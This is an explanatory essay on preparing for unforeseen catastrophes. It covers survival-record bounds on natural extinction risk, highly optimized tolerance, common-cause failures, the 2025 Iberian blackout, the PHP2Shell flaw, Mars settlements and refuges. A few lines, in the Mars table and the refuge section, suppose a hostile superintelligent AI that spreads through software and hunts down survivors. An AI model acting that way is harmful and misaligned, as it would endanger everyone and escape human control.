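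Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Wildavsky and Weiner feared this kind of exhaustion. One way to avoid it is to prepare for a class of threats instead of each threat separately. Christopher Wormald, the senior civil servant at the health department, told the inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about "flexible capabilities". Testing and contact tracing, for example, would help against many infections.

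### A ceiling on natural risks that nobody has listed

Hallett notes that Britain's 2019 assessment also left out any risk that officials thought had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring within one to two years. Officials can apply a cut-off like this only to hazards they have thought of. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the age of our species to put an upper bound on the combined probability of extinction from all natural hazards, including those nobody has thought of.

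They assume that natural extinction has a constant rate, *μ* per year. The probability that a species survives for *t* years is then:

*P*(survival to *t*) = *e*^(−*μt*)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate *μ* were 1 in 10,000, the probability of surviving that long would be *e*^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The upper limit on *μ* depends on the lowest survival probability an analyst will accept as plausible. A survival probability of one in ten gives a limit of 2.3 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year, and one in a million gives about 1 in 14,000. A longer survival record would lower these limits.

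| Record of survival | Annual ceiling, allowing luck of 1 in 10 | Annual ceiling, allowing luck of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 0.1% per century, and the true risk could be far lower. The bound applies only to extinction. Humanity could have survived many disasters that killed most people, and a similar disaster now might end modern civilisation.

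The obvious objection is survivorship bias, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. If humans needed about 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find a long record of survival however dangerous the world was, so they could learn nothing about the danger from that record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this is true only if science could not have come much earlier. Suppose instead that science, and with it the ability to study the past, arises by chance at a rate *θ* per year. Among species that acquire it before going extinct, the average time taken is 1 ÷ (*θ* + *μ*). If science takes a million years on average but extinction takes only 1,000, the few species that acquire science will do so after about 1,000 years on average, and will see only a short record behind them. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high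 extinction rate. In this model, the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to arise.

The reply fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is suggestive, but early art is far from science. Their comparison with other species is probably stronger evidence, since human scientists could exist whether or not those species survived. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, is well below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 per year.

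This calculation puts no useful limit on the risk from new technologies, because it assumes that the danger has stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If we again allow that surviving this long took one-in-ten luck, the formula with *t* = 81 gives a ceiling of about 1 in 35 per year, which rules out very little, and for a technology invented last year it rules out nothing.

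Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human activity probably poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does, though they concede that this view relies far more on speculation. As an illustration, they use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their highest upper limit for the annual risk from nature.

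Some hazards are partly natural. A new disease might once have died out with an isolated group of people, but air travel can now carry it around the world. The survival record still gives some information about such hazards. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than it was for our ancestors.

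## How defences tuned to expected hazards become fragile to others

Britain's planners expected influenza, and much of their preparation was of little use against Covid-19. The theory of *highly optimized tolerance*, introduced in 1999, offers a general explanation for such failures. When people or natural selection tune a system to perform well despite common disturbances, it becomes robust to those but very sensitive to others, including flaws in its own design. If the theory is right, better protection against expected hazards can leave people worse off when something else happens.

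### A forest planted for the wrong sparks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with an imaginary forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Each site holds a tree or is empty. If a single spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. Empty sites stop the fire. The forester wants the highest yield, which is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark.

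If the forester scatters trees at random, planting more of them raises the yield only up to a point. Above a critical density of about 59%, most of the trees join into one cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly all of it. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield. In the example, most of them land near one corner. Carlson and Doyle add trees one at a time, each where it raises the expected yield most. This leaves lines of empty sites that act as firebreaks, close together near that corner and far apart elsewhere, and the yield can exceed 90%.

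Fires near the corner are then frequent but tiny. The large patches elsewhere seldom burn because few sparks reach them. Fire sizes follow a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which each doubling of size divides the frequency by about the same factor.

If sparks become equally likely everywhere, a patch's chance of catching fire depends on its area, so the large patches burn most often. Carlson and Doyle find that the frequency of a fire then rises in proportion to its size. The planned forest is also sensitive to small mistakes, since one tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through. The forester can reduce these dangers by planting fewer trees than would maximise the yield, and Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly leave such a margin.

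### Two hazards and one budget

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, strip the problem down to dividing a fixed budget among several hazards. Suppose a town has a budget of 1 for flood and earthquake defences, and exactly one of these disasters will strike. The loss is 1 divided by the amount the town spent on that hazard. Forecasters put the probability of a flood at 0.99 and of an earthquake at 0.01. If the town spends *r* on floods, then:

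expected loss = 0.99/*r* + 0.01/(1 − *r*)

At the best split, moving a little money from one defence to the other would reduce one expected loss by as much as it raised the other. This happens when 0.99/*r*² equals 0.01/(1 − *r*)², so the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. A flood is 99 times as likely as an earthquake, but flood defences get only about ten times as much money, 0.91 against 0.09. The expected loss is 1.20. With an even split, the loss would be 2.00 whichever disaster came.

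If the forecast reverses the two probabilities, the tuned split has an expected loss of 10.85, while the even split's is still 2.00. If the chance of such a reversal is *e*, the tuned split's expected loss is 1.20 + 9.65*e*, so the even split does better once *e* passes about 8%. Much smaller forecast errors can also make the even split better, since it does better whenever the true probability of an earthquake is above 9.1%, which is also the earthquake's share of the budget in the tuned split.

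Doyle and Carlson warn that wrong probabilities can lead designers to misallocate resources, "sometimes with disastrous effects", particularly for hazards they thought unlikely and so did little to protect against.

### Does the fragility come from optimising or from overconfidence?

The tuned split is best only for a town that fully trusts the forecast. If the town instead allows a 10% chance that the probabilities are reversed, the overall probability of an earthquake is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108, and the square-root rule gives earthquakes 26% of the budget.

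| How the town splits its budget | Flood / earthquake share | Expected loss if the forecast is right | Expected loss if it is reversed | Average with a 10% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the forecast | 91% / 9% | 1.20 | 10.85 | 2.16 |
| Splits evenly | 50% / 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Allows for a 10% chance of reversal | 74% / 26% | 1.37 | 3.85 | 1.62 |
| Trusts the forecast but gives large losses extra weight | 82% / 18% | 1.26 | 5.58 | 1.69 |

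The town that allows for error is still optimising, and on average it does better than both the town that trusts the forecast and the one that splits evenly. Most of the fragility in this example therefore comes from overconfidence. An even split is best on average only if the chance of reversal is 50%, when the forecast is uninformative. The town that allows for error would still lose 3.85 after a reversal, a risk it accepts for a better average. A town that cared only about the worst case, as under the minimax rule of decision theory, would split evenly.

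A simulation of evolving forests also suggests that optimisation is not the main cause of this fragility. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated 1,000 small forests that reproduce with occasional mutations and compete for space. Forests called "hares" compete on how well each survives a single random spark, while "tortoises" compete on their average performance over every possible spark, weighted by its probability. A forest dies if fire leaves less than 40% of its grid covered in trees.

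The hares lose their firebreaks in the corner that sparks rarely reach. This lets them hold more trees, and for long periods they take nearly all the space. Then a spark lands in that corner and almost wipes them out. They recover only because the simulation reserves 50 places for each type. Selection has tuned the tortoises to the same pattern of sparks, but they survive these events because their tuning accounts for the rare ones.

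The pattern of sparks never changes in this experiment, so it tests the neglect of rare events rather than true surprises. Zhou and colleagues also describe an unpublished variant in which some forests evolved under evenly spread sparks. These forests developed an even grid of firebreaks and almost never suffered a large extinction, but they did worse than specialists where sparks were concentrated. Competition creates a similar problem for organisations, because one that pays for protection against a rare hazard will look inefficient in most years.

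Even a designer with a perfect forecast can end up with a fragile system by maximising average yield. This approach treats losing a whole forest as only ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) gives large losses extra weight. In its simulation of a forest 128 sites on a side, this weighting lowers the average yield only from 90.4% to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with stronger risk aversion, and eliminates fires that destroy the whole forest.

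Newman and colleagues conjecture that the same caution would help if the sparks changed, because the largest patches are smaller. The two-hazard example is consistent with this. In the last row of the table, the town fully trusts the forecast but minimises the average *square* of the loss. Its expected loss rises by only about 5% if the forecast is right, and falls by almost half if the forecast is reversed. Newman and colleagues warn that risk aversion could have larger drawbacks in other models. *Optimal design with uncertainties* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an engineering problem with random inputs, where a risk-averse method gave up some average performance for robustness.

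Designers may also have a reason to be less cautious. In *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), methods that could disregard the worst scenarios in the data scored considerably better than risk-averse ones. An engineer judged by such a score has an incentive to discard an outlier that might be the only warning in the records.

Some fragility would remain even with good forecasts and cautious designers. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical and numerical evidence that large networks of a simple (linear) kind cannot both respond very efficiently to signals and be highly robust to changes in their own connections. Extra protection can also create weaknesses. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, notes that a new component may steady a system under some conditions and make it more vulnerable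 under others.

### Hazards missing from the budget

Every split in the table assumes that the town has listed the hazard that strikes. If an unlisted hazard such as a wildfire strikes, the town has spent nothing on it, and the formula gives an infinite loss. Real losses are limited, but for an existential hazard the limit is the loss of everything. Allowing for errors in the probabilities does not solve this, because an unlisted hazard has no probability to adjust.

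Suppose the example also includes a general resilience measure that buys *k* units of protection against every hazard for each unit of money spent. Giving *N* listed hazards one unit of protection each costs *N* with specific defences and 1/*k* with the general measure, so the general measure is cheaper whenever *k* is greater than 1/*N*. It must be more than half as effective as a specific defence if there are two hazards, but only more than 5% as effective if there are twenty. Wildavsky's point that the list of possible dangers never ends is therefore an argument for general measures even when they are rather weak. It does not support a measure that would do nothing against the worst hazards, for which *k* is zero.

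The immune system has a similar trade-off. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes a model of ageing in which memory cells, each tuned to a past infection, gradually replace "naive" cells, which can respond to new ones. The modelled body becomes better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even if none of its cells wear out. Cell deterioration may also contribute to immune decline in real people.

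### Objections to the theory

Carlson and Doyle say that their model forest is "at best remotely connected with forest management", and their evidence about real systems is mostly statistical. The theory's predictions fitted well when Doyle and Carlson compared them with the sizes of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995, and with 130,000 downloads from the early web. But they concede that nobody had deliberately optimised these forests or websites as a whole, and that historical fires without human intervention seem to follow much the same pattern. The fit is therefore weak evidence that design produced the pattern.

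The predictions also depend on which version of the theory one uses. Newman and colleagues calculate that in the forest model, fires at least ten times as large should be about 32 times as rare. In real forests they are only about three times as rare. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, trace the difference to how plentiful the firebreaks are, and find that the version with sparse firebreaks matches real fires. This explains the discrepancy, but a theory that can fit both patterns is harder to refute. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle assumed three other power laws to obtain their own, although two would have been enough.

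In a more direct test, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for fragile points in three computer models of the cell cycle (*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*). They report that such points are targets in clinical cancer trials, but finding fragile points does not show that optimisation created them.

These are serious problems for highly optimized tolerance as an explanation of why so many systems follow power laws. They matter less for choosing defences, because the two-hazard result depends only on a limited budget and losses that shrink as spending grows.

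### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire national electricity supply in a cascade lasting about 90 seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that this was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

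Both countries had an automatic defence against a sudden loss of power stations. When supply falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and the defence disconnects some customers to restore the balance. But the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and each loss raised it further, causing more to disconnect. Disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage and can raise it. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), found that the defence activated in both countries but could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature". Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), also reported that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. Red Eléctrica had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the association's findings support it on this point.

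The blackout fits the theory only in part. The defence was suited to a different kind of failure, as the theory predicts, but engineers already understood excessive voltage, so the hazard was not unforeseeable. The expert panel blamed a "perfect storm of multiple factors", according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). To match the two-hazard example, the case would also need evidence that spending on this defence left too little for voltage control. ENTSO-E says operators can already deploy the technology its recommended improvements rely on, which suggests that the gap was due more to planning than to an unavoidable trade-off.

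Two less specialised features of the grid limited the damage. Protective devices kept the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe, and France was only marginally affected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Red Eléctrica says the connection with France was then crucial to restoring Spain's supply.

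## When backups fail together

A backup helps only if it survives whatever disabled the original, as the French grid did in the Iberian blackout. Adding more backups does not guarantee that any will survive. In a *common-cause failure*, several backups fail at once because of something they share, such as a location, a design or a supplier.

### Copies, different designs and separation

"Redundancy" often refers to three precautions that protect against different things.

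| Precaution | Example | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | Three identical pumps in one room | Failures that strike one unit at a time, such as wear | A flaw in the design, or a fire in the room |
| Different designs | A diesel pump and an electric pump in one room | A flaw in either design | A fire in the room |
| Physical separation | Identical pumps in different buildings | A fire in one building | A flaw in the design, or a hazard that spreads |

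The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. Each had its own pumps and fluid, and the pumps drew on differently designed power sources. Aviation experts thought it practically impossible to lose all three. But the systems were not separated enough. Their lines all ran through the same section of the aircraft, and a single accident destroyed that section, as *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) recounts.

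### The arithmetic of shared causes

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with several brake circuits. If each circuit has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, two independent circuits have a 1 in 100 chance of both failing, and three have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all failing. Each extra circuit makes total failure ten times less likely, but only if the circuits are independent.

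Nuclear engineers allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. Suppose each unit fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures comes from a cause that disables every unit. The probability that all *n* units fail is then approximately:

*P*(all fail) = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]^*n*

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every unit fail, and the second is the chance that every unit fails for its own reasons. If *p* is 0.1 and *β* is also 0.1, three backups all fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.0107.

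| Number of backups | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0108 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |

When 10% of failures are shared, going from three backups to five barely reduces the probability that all of them fail, and no number of backups brings it below 0.01. Making the three backups less alike, so that only 1% of failures are shared, reduces it to 0.0020. After the second or third backup, money is therefore usually better spent on different designs and locations than on more copies.

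The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause disables every unit. Real causes often spare some, and more detailed models allow for this. The difference matters for human survival, because one remaining refuge out of twenty might be enough.

### Why an unforeseen hazard is the hardest case

Engineers can estimate *β* from records of past failures or by listing what the backups have in common. Either way, the estimate depends on which hazard they consider. Three seed banks on different continents are nearly independent if the hazard is fire, but not if it is a flaw in a freezing method that all three use.

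Nobody can make such a list for an unforeseeable hazard. The backups certainly share something, but nobody knows whether it matters until the hazard strikes. Suppose planners are 90% confident that only 1% of failures are shared, but allow a 10% chance that an unknown hazard would disable all the backups whenever it disabled one. The probability that three backups all fail is then 0.9 × 0.0020 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.012. This is about six times the figure for planners who are certain that only 1% of failures are shared, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that all failures are shared.

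The best available answer is to vary whatever is cheap to vary, including locations, energy sources, crops, software and staff. Response diversity, as described by Carpenter and colleagues, is valuable for this reason, but planners would have to guess which differences will matter. Some features are impossible to vary. People in every refuge would need oxygen, water and food, and copies of one AI model would share nearly all their flaws.

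Deliberate attacks are worse still, because an attacker will search for the shared weakness. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a paper on guarding nuclear sites, Bunn (2004) points out that intelligent attackers may find a strategy that the designers of the defences never thought of.

### How extra protection can reduce safety

In the beta-factor model, an extra backup is at worst useless, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that it can do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, and gave three reasons.

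One reason is that each new unit may damage the others. Farnam Street reproduces Sagan's example of an airliner on which 40% of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, disable all the other engines. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is far too high for a real engine but makes the sums easy, the aircraft loses all power with the following probabilities:

- one engine: 10.0%
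- two engines: 8.2%
- three engines: 11.5%
- four engines: 15.1%

Two engines are the safest choice here, and would be even if the failure rate were much lower. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. Adding guards to a guard force carries a similar risk, because each new guard might secretly be working with the attackers.

Sagan's second reason is *social shirking*, when people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. It affects guards, who know they have backups, but not machines such as pumps. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together stop 84% of attacks, and six stop none.

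Bunn shows how much this depends on the form of the assumption. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force improves until it has five guards, when it is about 92% effective as a whole, and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the force becomes almost perfectly effective. With more guards, a facility can also require that nobody perform a critical task alone, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Bunn found no public data on how strong these effects are, and suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that facilities already stage.

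The third reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. On the cold night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters stopped supporting a postponement after an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had made both seals less elastic, and both failed.

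Others attribute the same decision to pressure to launch on schedule, or to an engineering culture that had come to treat deviations as normal. The shared weakness of the seals is well established, but overconfidence in the backup is only one of several plausible reasons why the managers ignored it. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a later simulation that supports two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation tests whether his reasoning is consistent but doesn't test how real guards behave.

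Hidden dependence is the best supported of the three problems, because it has led to accidents whose physical causes investigators understand. Shirking and extra risk-taking could still affect defences against global catastrophes. For example, two neighbouring governments might each store less grain because they are counting on the other's reserve.

### One component under most websites

Much of the web depends on a single component, the programming language PHP, which runs on the servers behind nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take full control of a server.

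Krebs (2026) notes in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the publishing systems WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento all run on PHP. A charity with its main site on WordPress and a backup on Drupal in another country would have had copies, separation and apparent diversity, but an attacker might still have taken over both sites through the same PHP flaw.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses. A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team suspected that attackers might exploit it but found no way to do so, and could not agree on a fix that would not cause other problems. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

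On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. Krebs quotes the security firm Wiz as saying the attack was at the edge of what human researchers could achieve and that AI models had made it much easier. The flaw was therefore unforeseeable to nearly every website owner, although a few developers had known about part of it for two years. AI will probably expose more such shared weaknesses to both defenders and attackers.

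The feared wave of break-ins did not happen. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attackers made millions of attempts within a day of the announcement, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this partly to the researchers and maintainers, who got fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release, and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

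Luck probably mattered more than the rush to protect sites, since a huge number of neglected sites also escaped (Hunt, 2026, *Weekly Update 527*). One researcher estimated that about half of all PHP sites run versions too old to receive the fixes (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). In December, Irei (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*) was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. A flaw in the same place that was easier to exploit could have done far more damage.

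Many sites also went down at once without any successful attack, because they shared the component. Governments, Nintendo, Japanese banks and airlines, and hundreds of others took sites offline as a precaution. Countries differed in how much they relied on PHP. In Russia it runs more than 90% of websites, according to Meduza's *Two critical PHP vulnerabilities threaten websites worldwide*.

Sharing a component has advantages too, since one team can repair it for everyone. Suppose every website uses the same language, which has a 10% chance of a disastrous flaw. If the sites were split evenly among ten languages, each with that same chance, an average of 10% of sites would still have a flaw, but the chance that all of them did would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion. Each of the ten languages might also get less scrutiny. If this doubled the chance of a flaw, the average share of flawed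 sites would rise to 20%, but the chance that all had one would still be only about 1 in 10 million. A single well-checked language might therefore be better at limiting the average loss, while diversity is much better at keeping some sites working. These figures assume that the flaws are independent, which they would not be if the languages shared code.

### Settlements beyond Earth

A settlement on Mars would be physically farther from Earth's catastrophes than any backup on Earth, but that distance does not help if the settlement needs regular deliveries from Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year, or 1,800 tonnes in total. Making more of it locally would reduce deliveries but require more power and more machinery, which also wears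 out.

If deliveries stopped, the time until an essential item ran out would be:

time = (stock − minimum safe stock) ÷ (yearly use and losses − yearly local production)

A settlement cut off from Earth can last only until its first essential supply runs out. If it has ten years of food but only two years of air filters, and cannot make more filters, it will last two years. Turyshev thinks habitats that can recover from breakdowns are a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, but that nobody can yet say when a settlement could continue without Earth. Until then, any catastrophe that stopped deliveries for long enough would make every settlement fail, however many there were.

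Even a self-sufficient settlement would be independent of only some catastrophes. The table gives rough judgements based on how each one spreads.

| Catastrophe | How it could reach Mars | Would a self-sufficient settlement be independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, super-eruption or nuclear winter on Earth | No direct route | Yes, almost entirely |
| Pandemic | Travellers and cargo | Mostly, if symptoms appear during the months of travel; less so if the disease stays hidden for years |
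| Software flaw or cyberattack | Communications and shared programs | Only if it runs different software or can cut the connection |
| War | Weapons, or political loyalties among the settlers | Only if neither side sees a reason to attack it |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | Signals, software and spacecraft | Probably not |
| Explosion of a nearby star | Radiation | No, because the distance between the planets is negligible on this scale |

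The value of such a settlement depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from catastrophes that stay on Earth. If they make up 60% of the risk, a settlement that always survived them would cut it by at most 60%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' view that human activity is probably more dangerous than nature does not determine this share, because some human-caused catastrophes, such as a nuclear winter, would also stay on Earth. But war, engineered disease and hostile AI could all follow people or their technology into space, so the share may be small.

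Several settlements would help most if they differed. Turyshev notes that shared power, cooling, software and raw materials create dependencies. Ten settlements with identical life-support systems could exchange spare parts, but one design flaw could endanger them all. Sagan also worried that people on Earth might take greater risks if they thought Mars would carry on the species, and that settlers who learned to move asteroids for mining could also aim them at Earth.

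Settlers could weaken some of these links by isolating new arrivals and by writing their own life-support software, or at least delaying updates until they had run safely elsewhere for a year. These precautions would be hardest to maintain in the early decades, when the settlement would depend on Earth for equipment, expertise and urgent software fixes.

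## Refuges, food reserves and the capacity to rebuild

A *refuge* is a place where a group of people could survive and then rebuild after a catastrophe that kills most others. Governments dug many shelters during the Cold War, but for a single hazard that they could describe. *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (Jebari 2015) proposes refuges against extinction events that nobody has thought of.

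### A barrier that does not depend on the cause

Jebari applies methods that engineers use against failures they cannot predict. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, its owners might allow only 50, or even 10, in case the steel is defective or the calculations are wrong. Engineers also build series of barriers, each able to prevent disaster by itself and as different as possible from the others. A medieval fortress had a moat, then walls, then defenders with boiling oil, and sometimes a secret exit for the nobility. A refuge would be like that exit, giving humanity a way to escape if the other barriers failed.

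Jebari's refuge would be underground, far from cities and military bases, with provisions for at least a few decades. About 150 people would live there at all times, roughly the number of stable relationships one person can maintain. The state would draft most of them at random, as American courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. Newcomers would first spend several weeks in quarantine. A small nuclear reactor would power the lamps for indoor farms.

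The refuge differs from a Cold War shelter mainly in having permanent residents. People enter a shelter when they see danger coming, and if an engineered microbe spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, they would carry it in with them. Residents already inside need no warning, so the refuge could work against a hazard that nobody recognised in time.

Jebari's guide to the cost of a refuge is an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would be far cheaper than the $700 billion Jebari estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people. The comparison is rough, since submarines do not grow their own food, and it leaves out the refuge's running costs.

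Keeping a refuge's residents on good terms may be harder than keeping them alive. Participants in Biosphere 2, a sealed-habitat experiment, ran short of food and oxygen and reported depression and factionalism. Residents might also open the door too early to look for relatives. Jebari suggests a temporary automatic lock, triggered by something like a dramatic fall in world share prices, or a rule that a majority must agree to open the door. Share prices seem a poor trigger for an unforeseeable hazard, because they fall only once traders notice it.

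### What each design quality covers

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists ten qualities of a successful refuge. Each deals mainly with one thing that planners cannot know in advance, though the pairings in this table are an interpretation.

| Quality | What planners cannot know |
|---|---|
| Isolation | How the harm will spread |
| Secrecy | What desperate survivors outside will do |
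| Self-sufficiency | How long outside supplies will be cut off |
| Continuous population | When the catastrophe will start, and whether anyone will notice |
| Accessibility | Which useful people will be outside at the time |
| Desirability | Whether anyone will want to live there in quiet decades |
| Pleasantness | How long the residents will have to stay |
| Monitoring of the outside world | When it will be safe to leave |
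| Sufficient founder population | Whether anyone else will survive |
| Resources for civilisation | Which seeds, tools and books will be left outside |

Some of these qualities conflict. A secret refuge is hard to reach, and Jebari's yearly rotation would make secrecy difficult, because after 20 years about 3,000 former residents would know where the refuge was.

Baum and colleagues regard complete isolation from the Earth's surface as the ideal, whether underground, under water or in space. But people, lamps and machines would overheat a sealed cave unless engineers piped the heat into rock, groundwater or ice. Chemists could synthesise food with less energy than it takes to grow crops under lamps, but the food might be less pleasant to eat. Turchin and Green (2019) note in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that islands only partly meet the ideal, because ships and aircraft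 can reach them.

Even a perfectly isolated refuge protects its residents only from harms that come from outside after it is sealed. If a chemical in everyday use turned out to cause sterility decades after exposure, every resident would have absorbed it before entering.

### Too large, too small, or already covered

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that refuges would rarely determine whether civilisation recovers. A refuge would do so only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could help civilisation recover when the people outside could not do so alone.

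Beckstead goes through the catastrophes that writers on the subject have proposed. Many are too destructive. A hostile AI or an alien invader could hunt down the people in a refuge, and a physics accident that destroyed the planet would destroy the refuge too. Earthquakes and hurricanes are too small, since they leave most of the world intact. Supernovae and climate change would damage the environment for so long that the residents would have nothing to come out to. (For climate change this seems too strong, because people could still live in much of the world.)

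Between these extremes, a refuge would matter most if its residents were the only survivors. Beckstead finds only two proposed catastrophes where this is plausible, and doubts both. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to leave long-lasting radioactive fallout. No one is publicly known to have built one, and it would be hard to spread the fallout evenly enough to kill everyone. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, but its makers would have to infect even the most remote communities.

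Other people already have some of the protection that a refuge would offer:

- Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with 4.5 months of food.
- American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay under water for over 90 days.
- More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live apart from the rest of the world and do not depend on its technology.

These refuges offer incomplete protection. Submarine crews have been overwhelmingly male, and most bunkers are empty until someone raises an alarm. Uncontacted peoples might keep humanity alive but never rebuild an industrial society. Beckstead takes this possibility seriously, citing the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that industrial technology arose from a particular European culture and might otherwise never have appeared.

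Beckstead also replies to Jebari that if refuges are unsuited to nearly every catastrophe on the list, the natural assumption is that they would be unsuited to most unforeseen ones. This is a reasonable starting point and a reason to expect little from refuges, but it does not show that they would fail against an unknown hazard. The list contains only catastrophes people have imagined, and dramatic forces that destroy everything are easy to imagine. It also leaves out unrelated catastrophes that happen to coincide.

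Beckstead thinks refuges are more likely to help in two less dramatic cases. In a global famine, a hidden refuge might still have food after all other stores had been looted or shared until they ran out. After a social collapse, its residents might be the only survivors with food, tools, skills and an organisation in one place. Even so, Beckstead suspects that money would do more good spent on preventing particular catastrophes, storing food and skills more widely, or testing ways to increase food production quickly.

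### How likely is a handful of survivors?

Beckstead's objection depends on how often a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone but not quite everyone. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, offers a way to estimate this. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that the severity *S* exceeds some level *s* roughly follows a power law:

*P*(*S* > *s*) = *ks*^(−*α*)

For deaths in wars, *α* is about 0.41. This means that a war twice as large is only about 25% rarer, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest wars. For terrorist attacks, *α* is about 1.4, so smaller attacks account for a larger share of the expected deaths.

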